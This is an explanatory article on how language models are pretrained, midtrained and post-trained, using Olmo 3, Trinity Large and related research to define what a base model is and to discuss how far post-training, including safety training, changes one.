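# Base models and their derivatives: how language models are trained, made safe, released and modified

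## How a language model is trained and released

A language model is a computer program that takes text as input and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Developers usually build one in two phases. They first train it to predict text, using trillions of words from web pages, scientific papers and computer code, which produces a base model. A base model will continue a recipe if a user types the opening, but it may respond to a question with either an answer or five more questions of the same kind. The developers then train the base model further until it behaves as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

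The assistant is a derivative of the base model. A derivative is a model made from another model's weights or outputs, and nearly every model that people use is one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can make further derivatives, with or without the developer's approval.

### Tokens, weights and loss

Before text enters a model, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary. To produce an answer, the surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

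A language model turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers in this calculation that are set by training are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and once training stops they determine the model's behaviour. The "7B" or "32B" in a model's name is the number of weights in billions. Weights are commonly stored at two bytes each, so a 32B model is a file of about 64 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

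Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, and this measure is the loss. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N and a model with weights θ, it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, a token with a probability of one half adds 0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training software calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. The method can use so much text because nobody has to label it, since the right answer is the next token.

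A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Every checkpoint is a complete model that someone could run, and training can resume from it on the same data or on different data. "Base model" and "assistant" are names for particular checkpoints.

### The stages of Olmo 3

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, published the data and checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3, a family of 7B and 32B models from late 2025. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), describes how Ai2 made the models. The broad order of the training stages is typical, but their proportions may not match those of the largest models, because Olmo 3 is small and a year old.

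The table gives the amounts for Olmo 3 Think, the version that produces a long chain of reasoning before its answer. It lists the data for post-training, meaning all training after the base model, in examples, pairs and prompts, the units the developers use.

| Stage | What training optimises | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | next-token loss | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
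| Midtraining | next-token loss | 100 billion tokens | two runs of 100 billion tokens, averaged |
| Long-context extension | next-token loss | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | next-token loss on example answers | 2.27 million examples | 2.25 million examples |
| Preference training | higher probability for the better of two answers | up to 200,000 pairs | up to 200,000 pairs |
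| Reinforcement learning | a score from an automatic check or a judge model | about 105,000 prompts | about 105,000 prompts |

**Pretraining** accounts for most of the computing. Web pages supply 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, academic PDFs 14% and code about 7%; the rest is mathematics and a little Wikipedia. To select the web pages, Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.7 billion, and three rounds of removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then sorted the remaining documents by topic and estimated quality, discarded the bottom 40% within each topic and repeated the best material up to seven times. They held back question-and-answer pairs and chats for later because there is too little such data to matter among trillions of tokens, and because its outsized effect on test scores makes other sources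 hard to compare.

The 32B model trained on 8.4 million tokens per update for roughly 650,000 updates. Training took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and another 35 days on 1,024.

**Midtraining** uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text. Olmo 3's midtraining mix is about one-fifth mathematics and one-fifth code, much of it generated or rewritten by other models. The rest includes question-and-answer sets and the better web pages and PDFs. Although the mix amounts to under 2% of the pretraining total, midtraining raised the 7B model's combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9.

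About 8% of the mix is worked reasoning generated by other models, and another 6% is instruction data, meaning requests paired with answers. Of two otherwise similar 100-billion-token runs, the one that included this material scored higher on every group of tests, averaging 50.7 against 48.8. Because of this material, Olmo 3 Base has already trained on assistant-style text before post-training begins, and researchers disagree about whether such a checkpoint is still a base model in the full sense.

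For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged model scored nearly three points higher in mathematics than the better of the two runs. Averaging worked because both runs started from the same checkpoint. Outsiders use the same method to combine models that others have published.

The model then goes through a short **long-context extension**, training on long documents so that it can handle 65,536 tokens at a time instead of 8,192. About a third of the data is long documents, and the rest comes from the midtraining mix to limit the damage to other skills. The 32B model's mathematics score still fell from 69.7 to 61.4. The checkpoint at the end of this stage is Olmo 3 Base.

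Developers extend a model's context at different stages of training. Meta did so before midtraining for Llama 3.1, while the makers of GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, did so after supervised fine-tuning.

### From base model to assistant

**Supervised fine-tuning** applies the same next-token loss to prompts followed by the answers the developer wants. Usually only the answer tokens count towards the loss. The text also follows a chat format, in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Ettinger and colleagues had tried including these tokens in midtraining but removed them because the resulting base models kept emitting them. The score on one test of school mathematics fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the stray tokens broke the software that extracts the answers.

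Most of the example answers for Olmo 3 Think came from other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The prompts are mainly about mathematics, science and code. About 4% are safety prompts, and preference training also uses similar safety data.

**Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the checkpoint at which the stage began. In many systems, people or a judge model choose the better answer. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers instead took the chosen answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better.

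An experiment on a 7B development checkpoint shows why this is a separate stage. The checkpoint's average score was 70.3. It fell to 64.5 when the developers continued supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, but rose to 72.9 when they trained on the same answers paired with the bad ones. The chosen answers had become too weak to be worth imitating, but the model could still learn from how they differed from the bad ones.

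**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own scored answers instead of on example answers. The model generates a group of answers to one prompt, and software scores each of them. A program compares mathematics answers with the known solution, runs tests on code, and checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model scores those answers between 0 and 1.

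Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose three out of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.375, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the software discards it and draws another.

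The training used few prompts but a lot of computation. Answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and for the 32B model, 20 machines generated answers while 8 updated the weights. After the first release, Ai2 continued the run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which raised the score on a test of precise instruction-following from 47.6 to 68.1.

Most of the money goes into training the base model. Getting from random weights to the first 32B Think model took about 56 days, 47 of them for the base model and 9 for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million at rental prices, excluding the research that led to the recipe. Someone who starts from a finished base model avoids most of that cost.

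### Where the released models branch off

Olmo 3 is a small family tree, and its branches do not all leave the trunk at the base model.

| Released model | Starting checkpoint | Training added |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base (7B, 32B) | random weights | pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B, 32B) | Olmo 3 Base | supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning |
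| Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) | Olmo 3 Think, 750 steps into reinforcement learning | the same run continued to 2,300 steps |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (7B), Olmo 3.1 Instruct (32B) | Think after supervised fine-tuning | its own supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (7B) | Olmo 3 Base | reinforcement learning only |

Ai2 started the Instruct models, which answer without a visible chain of reasoning, from the half-finished Think model rather than directly from the base model. This scored better in a test at the 7B size, averaging 47.8 against 44.5. The Instruct models' answers stayed short and showed no remnants of the reasoning format. A model can therefore be built from another post-trained model without its visible behaviour showing it.

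RL-Zero skips supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Ai2 made it for research on what reinforcement learning alone does to a base model. There are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, and one for a mixture of these.

### Hosted access and published weights

A developer can let people use a model in two ways. The first is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send text through a website or a programming interface (API) and receive text back. The developer can filter both the users' text and the model's replies, suspend accounts, or quickly replace the model. Some services let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, but the altered weights also stay on the server. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini is available only through hosted access.

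Developers can instead publish the weights, usually on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts models for download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline, train it further and share the result. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply to copies run elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

A developer can offer the same model both online and as a download. Ai2 released the Olmo 3.1 checkpoints in its online playground and as downloads on the same day, with an API to follow.

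An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if everything else, including the training data, stays private. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of Olmo, uses the stronger term *fully open* for a model released with its weights, full training data, code and recipes, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. It describes Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 as open-weight only.

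An open-weight release may leave out the base model. Qwen 3 32B, the closest rival to Olmo 3 Think at its size, can be downloaded only in its post-trained form. By contrast, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry names both the base model and the end model and links to the training data for each stage of base-model training. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Olmo 3's released materials are enough to retrain the models from scratch, but that Olmo 3 trails the top frontier models.

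Fully open models remain a minority, made mostly by research groups. Others include Stanford's Marin, the Swiss model Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced five more fully open base models in *Introducing Olmicro*, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights.

Developers need only a model's weights to make a derivative, but the training data help researchers find out where the model's behaviour came from. For instance, researchers working with open-weight models had found that reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards could raise test scores as much as learning with real ones. A likely explanation is that the undisclosed training data already contained the test questions, and any further training helped the models reproduce the memorised answers. Ettinger and colleagues could search their own data for test questions and remove the matches. They then trained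 Olmo 3 Base with random rewards as a check, and its scores stayed flat or fell.

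## What makes a model a base model

A base model is a checkpoint from before post-training. This definition is easy to apply to Olmo 3, because Ai2 published every stage. It is harder to apply to other models, partly because developers now put assistant-style text into the earlier stages and people also use "base model" to mean other things.

### Foundation, base and parent models

**Foundation model** is the widest term, and it describes how a model can be used. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that learns from broad data, generally without human labels, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples include GPT-3, which continues text, BERT, which fills in missing words, and CLIP, which matches images to captions. They decided against "language model" because the idea extended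 to images and other data, and against "general-purpose model" because it hid how unfinished such a model is. The term is not precisely defined. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) counts a crawl of the web as broad data and weather records as narrow, but finds none of the available definitions fully satisfying.

An assistant can be a foundation model too, whatever post-training it has had. A general chatbot fits the 2021 definition if, for example, a law firm adapts it to draft contracts and a hospital adapts it to write letters.

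The term **base model** describes a model's training history. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a long post from Anthropic, uses it for models that have gone through pretraining but no later phase, regardless of how broad the data were or whether anyone builds on the result.

The **parent model** of a derivative is the model its maker started from. Hugging Face, confusingly, labels it the "base model". People who upload a fine-tuned model, a merge or a compressed copy can name its source in a field called "base_model", and the example in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model. In *Add base_model*, a discussion on the site, one user asked for a different name, and the reply was that the field "should be seen as parent model", meaning the most immediate ancestor. The same discussion links to a merge called Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct,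 whose "base model" entry lists Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant, seven times.

A model can fit any one of these terms without fitting the other two. The first two models in the table are real, and the last three are invented.

| Model | Foundation model? | Base model? | Parent model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base | yes | yes | yes, of Olmo 3 Think |
| Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct | yes | no | yes, of the 120B merge |
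| A new general assistant that nobody has modified | yes | no | no |
| A model that only continues weather reports, and that nobody has modified | no | yes | no |
| A spam filter built from a language model, which someone then compressed | no | no | yes, of the compressed copy |

The "base model" listed for a derivative on Hugging Face may be an assistant that has already had safety training. A researcher who tested such a model would learn little about what pretraining alone produces.

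### How a base model behaves

Given a question, a base model writes whatever tends to follow such a question in its training data, which may not be an answer.

Slides from a 2026 University of Washington course compare outputs before and after post-training for the question "What is 2+2?" In the example with pretraining alone, the question appears between "Q:" and "A:". The output is "Four. But when you differentiate it, it becomes 0," followed by a new heading, in Chinese, about how fast one would have to move to catch up with light, and a paragraph on special relativity. After post-training, the output is "2 + 2 equals 4."

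The base model got the sum right. It kept writing after the answer because text on the web usually continues, and nothing in its training favoured stopping there.

The RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly compares how a base model and a model derived from it respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush and then, in the version printed in the book's *Lecture 1*, continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by post-training that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

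A base model also does not write as one fixed speaker. Marks and colleagues print a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To plausibly continue a story like this, a political speech or a forum argument, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas and compare the model to an author. The assistant is another persona that a base model can write, and it has no special status until the prompt or further training gives it one.

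*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first word or two of a reply can change which speaker a base model writes as. The researchers gave the 7B version of Olmo 3 Base the harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?" (stop a running program), with plain labels for a user and an assistant. When the model wrote the whole reply, it explained which command to use. When the researchers wrote the first word or two, the model sometimes repeated the question before answering it, and sometimes wrote as the person asking: "I'm trying to kill a Python process. How do I do that?"

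The reason is visible in how the probability of a reply breaks down. For a prompt x, an opening c and the rest of the reply y,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The probability of a response is the chance that it begins in a particular way multiplied by the chance of what follows, given that beginning. A base model often spreads probability over openings that belong to quite different kinds of document. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Olmo 3 7B Base solved 42% when it generated its own opening. It solved 78% when Wang and colleagues made every reply begin with a full stop, a paragraph break and the word "Okay". When the reply began with "Answer" instead, the typical response was five tokens long and 17% were right.

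A base model may score low because it lacks the ability, or only because it was continuing the wrong sort of document. One base model given a good opening scored slightly higher than its version trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 75%. But Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama 3.1 8B.

### Making a base model answer

The usual way to get answers from a base model is to write a document in which an answer would naturally come next. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Peru, the boiling point of water and the author of *Emma*, with a short answer below each question, and ends with "What is 2+2?" and a blank. Because every earlier question has a brief, correct answer, "4" is by far the most likely continuation. The model would then probably write a fifth question, so the software running it has to cut the text off. Wang and colleagues, for instance, stopped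 each reply as soon as the model began to write the user's next message.

Language models first became good at picking up tasks from their prompts with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to do this or expected it to. In 2021, Anthropic researchers turned a base model into a basic assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Bill Yuchen Lin later built BaseChat, a public demo in which examples in the prompt let visitors chat with untuned models.

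Prompting a base model with examples does not change its weights. Without the examples, the model goes back to continuing whatever text it receives. In Anthropic's summary of the *persona selection model*, the assistant at this point is "pure roleplay". A prompted base model is therefore still a base model, although a user who sees only the replies might not be able to tell.

### Trinity Large and the midtraining boundary

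Defined by its training history, a base model is one that has been through pretraining and nothing after it. Few current models labelled "base" would meet this definition. In January 2026 the American company Arcee AI released three checkpoints from one training run and called two of them "base". Its *Trinity Large* announcement describes a model with 400 billion weights, about 13 billion of which are active for any one token. The company trained it on 17 trillion tokens, in phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion.

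Arcee's Trinity-Large-Base is the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is from the end of the first 10 trillion tokens, which included no instruction data, and before annealing, when developers gradually reduce the size of weight updates. The third checkpoint, Preview, has had light post-training and works as a chatbot. Arcee said it released TrueBase because "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in", which leaves researchers with few large models that show what plain text prediction produces.

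TrueBase can be useful for answering questions. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* model card, it solved 80% of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt contained eight worked examples.

Even TrueBase was trained partly on machine-written text. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the run, mostly by having models rephrase existing text. The last two phases total only 7 trillion tokens, so if Arcee used everything the supplier generated, at least a trillion machine-written tokens went into the first phase, and therefore into TrueBase.

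Whether Trinity-Large-Base counts as a base model depends on whether midtraining belongs with pretraining or post-training, and developers use the term "midtraining" inconsistently. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the concept "theoretically nebulous". Microsoft used the term for a phase that added languages and long documents, the makers of Yi-Lightning for a gradual shift in the data, and Ai2 for annealing on a better data mix. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data, often including instructions, with some of the original general data. If the phase includes no general data, the paper calls it continued pretraining.

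Researchers also disagree about how much a little instruction data matters. Tu and colleagues cite work in which instruction data made up only 1% of the training samples and still greatly reduced the fine-tuning needed later. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect. They trained models of up to a billion weights, replaced 5% of the text in the later part of training with instructions, and then fine-tuned the models on a small set of example answers. The largest model's loss on held-out answers was 3.316 with or without the instructions. But those models are tiny, and loss is a poor guide to whether a model will act like an assistant. In Olmo 3, adding instruction data and worked reasoning raised test scores.

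Midtraining for agents stretches the definition of a base model further. An agent is a model that works through a task by running commands, editing files and reading the results. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA recipe that trains a finished base model on another 280 to 500 billion tokens. Most of this is ordinary material from software projects, with code changes and the discussions around them making up 41% and whole code repositories 20%. Another 20% is text repeated from pretraining. Records of agents carrying out tasks make up 10%, or about 50 billion tokens in the longest run.

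Training on those 50 billion tokens of agent records is hard to distinguish from supervised fine-tuning, because the records follow the chat format and only the assistant's turns count towards the loss. The official fine-tuning stage that follows has 100 billion tokens, twice as many. In a shorter trial of 100 billion tokens, the agent records also accounted for most of the improvement from midtraining. After identical fine-tuning, the model solved 63.5% of the software repair tasks in a standard test when midtraining included the records, 60.5% when it didn't, and 59.7% with no midtraining.

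Singhal and colleagues limit the records to 10–15% of the mix. They write that a mix made mostly of these records would amount to a much longer fine-tuning stage, which can leave less for reinforcement learning to improve. By their account, then, this midtraining differs from fine-tuning largely in its proportion of assistant data.

### Base models that already refuse

A model can behave like an assistant even when its developer leaves out instruction data, because people post chatbot conversations online and web crawlers collect them. The clearest sign of this is refusal, which researchers long assumed came only from post-training.

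Kissane and colleagues, in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones.

Copied chatbot text cannot fully explain the refusals. LLaMA 1 7B, one of the three models, was trained on data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it still refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were worded differently, though. They were short and blunt, and some expressed confusion about the request or ignorance of how to help. A commenter on the post suggests that people online commonly write "Sorry, I can't help with that" followed by "I don't know how to".

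The other two models provide less clean evidence. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. Qwen 1.5's developers did not disclose its data, but they mixed instruction data into the pretraining of its successor, Qwen2, and may well have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Going back to a checkpoint from before midtraining would not remove instruction data that was mixed into pretraining.

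The prompt affects how often a base model refuses at least as much as the training data does. In a follow-up test on Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, the refusal rate was 13% when the prompt had only labels for the user and the assistant. It rose to 100% when the prompt began with a short description of a helpful, detailed and polite AI assistant, although many of those refusals were again of the "I don't know how" kind. Because the weights were the same in both tests, it is misleading to give a single refusal rate for a base model.

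Olmo 3 is a more recent case, and its training data is open. Wang and colleagues gave the 7B base model 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound similar, and had another model judge eight replies to each. With no help from the researchers, the base model refused 56.3% of the time on the unsafe prompts and 5.5% on the safe ones, so it already distinguished the two fairly well. They also collected 1,800 documents from the pretraining and midtraining data in which a paragraph opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Nobody has yet retrained the model without such documents to see how far the refusals would drop.

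A model can also appear to refuse a harmful prompt because it lacks the ability to answer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa before any fine-tuning for that language, and the model "refused" all of them. A judge model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low in quality, and the tested model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It could hardly write Hausa, so it had little ability to produce harmful answers in the language.

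Apart from refusal, base models seem to contain much of the assistant's character, but not its identity as an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a pattern that marks the assistant persona in the internal activity of two post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Adding this pattern to the matching base models while they completed sentences about their own purpose and traits made them write as helpful kinds of people. The link between this character and being an AI seems to come mainly from post-training.

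### "Raw", "neutral" and "unaligned"

People often describe base models with one of these three words, and each is right in one sense and wrong in another.

A modern base model is "raw" in the sense that it has had no post-training, but many decisions go into selecting and preparing its training data. Ai2 discarded most of the web pages it started with, and Arcee's data supplier used models to rewrite trillions of tokens of text.

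A base model is neutral in the technical sense that its predictions do not lean towards outcomes the assistant would prefer. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) calls a base model a "neutral predictor" and gives an example from Marks and colleagues, in which a coin flip decides whether the assistant will get a harmful task or a harmless one. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treats the coin as fair, while the post-trained model puts noticeably more probability on whichever side leads to the harmless task.

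A base model's replies tend to reflect patterns in its training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a midtraining mix and training Olmo 3 7B on it. "Okay" opens 83% of the worked reasoning in the original mix, so after the swap "chicken" became a signal to start reasoning. When its replies began with "Chicken", the model solved 37.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mix. A model can learn associations about people, politics or AI systems in the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how training data shape the mixture of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays an AI.

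"Unaligned" is the most misleading of the three. Arcee uses it in TrueBase's model card to say, accurately, that nobody has trained the model for safety, helpfulness or a conversational tone. But readers may take the word to mean that a base model is hostile or will do whatever anyone asks, and neither is true of a model that refuses more than half of unsafe prompts. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute goals to a language model itself, and more sensible to discuss the goals of the characters it writes. On that view, a base model has no single set of values that could be aligned or misaligned. It can write a careful doctor or a con man, depending on the document. A developer who describes a model as "not post-trained" claims only what they know.

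### A working definition

A base model is a checkpoint trained from random weights to predict the next token, before any training stage made up mainly of example answers, preference pairs or scored attempts.

Olmo 3 Base, both Trinity checkpoints and NVIDIA's midtrained models are base models because assistant data made up only a small part of any one training stage. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skipped fine-tuning, but it is not a base model because it went through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts. BERT is not a base model because it was trained to predict masked tokens instead of the next token. A base model can also be a derivative. If a hospital trains Olmo 3 Base further on medical papers, the result is a new base model with Olmo 3 Base as its parent.

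The word "mainly" is vague. A model whose midtraining data is 10% agent records counts as a base model and one with 90% does not, but there is no natural cutoff between them, and two base models on either side of 10% may behave quite differently. Researchers studying what pretraining produces therefore need more than the label. It helps to know how many tokens the checkpoint was trained on, whether annealing had begun, and how much instruction data had been included by then.

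Many developers do not publish those figures, so outsiders often cannot verify the label. The definition is also vague about models like Trinity, whose pretraining text came in large part from other models. If some of those other models were assistants, a checkpoint trained without instruction data can still have learned from an assistant's writing.

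## What post-training changes and what it leaves in place

Post-training is short compared with the training of the base model, and researchers disagree about how much it can change. Some think it mostly selects among abilities and characters the base model already has, while others think enough reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Safety training uses the same methods, so how thoroughly it can remove a behaviour depends partly on the answer.

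### The ideal result of preference training

Preference training and reinforcement learning both push a model towards answers with high scores. The scores are imperfect, and a model pushed too far can write nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

For a prompt x, let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y | x) the probability after training, and r(x, y) the reward. The idealised goal is to find the π that maximises

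J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is zero when the two models' output probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

To find the best π, define

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

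Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r in the goal, and collecting terms, leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π\*(y | x)]

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best possible model is therefore π\*. Its probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

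Direct preference optimization, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3, solves this result for the reward. For two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels out, and the difference in reward equals β times the difference in log(π/π₀). Developers can therefore train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate model to score them.

Suppose a starting model refuses a harmful request 2% of the time and answers it 98% of the time. The developer gives refusals a reward of 1 and answers a reward of 0, and sets β = 0.1.

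| Reply | Starting probability | exp(reward/β) | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.02 | 22,026 | 440.5 | 0.998 |
| Answer | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

Refusal goes from rare to almost certain. With a stiffer penalty, β = 0.5, it would reach only 13%.

The harmful answer keeps a probability of about 1 in 450, so 1,000 sampled replies would have an 89% chance of including it at least once. Multiplication can't make a positive probability zero or a zero probability positive. It also preserves the ratios between answers with equal rewards, so if the starting model was twice as likely to give a detailed harmful answer as an equally rewarded vague one, the trained model still is.

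### Where real training departs from the ideal

Many developers leave the penalty out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a Chinese reasoning model, lists several recipes that dropped the penalty and still performed well. The developers of Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty kept their model so close to its starting point that its mathematics score stopped improving. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), however, training collapsed without a penalty, and a β as small as 0.0001 prevented the collapse.

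The model also learns only from answers that it happens to generate during training. Suppose a correct solution has a probability of one in a million. With β = 0.1, the formula predicts that training would raise this to about 2%. But if the software samples eight answers per prompt, the solution will almost never appear, and the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses one set of weights for all of them, so an update that changes the answer to one prompt can also change the answers to others that nobody scored. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions.

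Supervised fine-tuning doesn't follow the formula. Its example answers can come from another model, so they can include solutions the starting model would almost never write. In a simplified mathematical model of reasoning, Cheng and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a very small penalty keeps every strategy that works on the training problems, in the same proportions as the starting model, while fine-tuning keeps only the strategies in the examples.

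### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues gave the selection view its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. The argument for this view, extended to reinforcement learning, goes as follows:

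1. To predict varied text well, a base model has to learn the facts and skills behind that text.
2. A base model therefore gives good answers some probability, even if it usually continues in another way.
3. Post-training uses too little data to teach much that is new, and rewards can only strengthen answers that the model already produces.
4. The difference between a base model and its assistant is therefore mostly in how often each kind of answer appears.

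The phrase "already produces" is the weak point, because it could mean once in ten attempts or once in ten billion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that this kind of training makes no progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer. But the model changes during training, and late in a run it may produce answers that were out of reach at the start.

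The early evidence came mostly from chat. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a competent assistant by fine-tuning it on a small, hand-picked set of example answers, without reinforcement learning. That same year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared assistants with their base models token by token. The most likely next token was usually the same for both, and most of the differences were in stylistic words. Style matters a lot in chat, so these results are weaker evidence about mathematics or programming.

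Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, made a similar comparison on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions again, inserting the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

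Few tokens changed, but the changes went beyond style. Starting every reply with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered only 35% of the gain. The trained model also often writes "Wait", usually before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule reduced success to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and none of the simple rules the researchers tried reproduced their effect.

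### Giving the base model more attempts

If a base model already has an ability but rarely uses it, sampling more answers should reveal it. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Average success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first.

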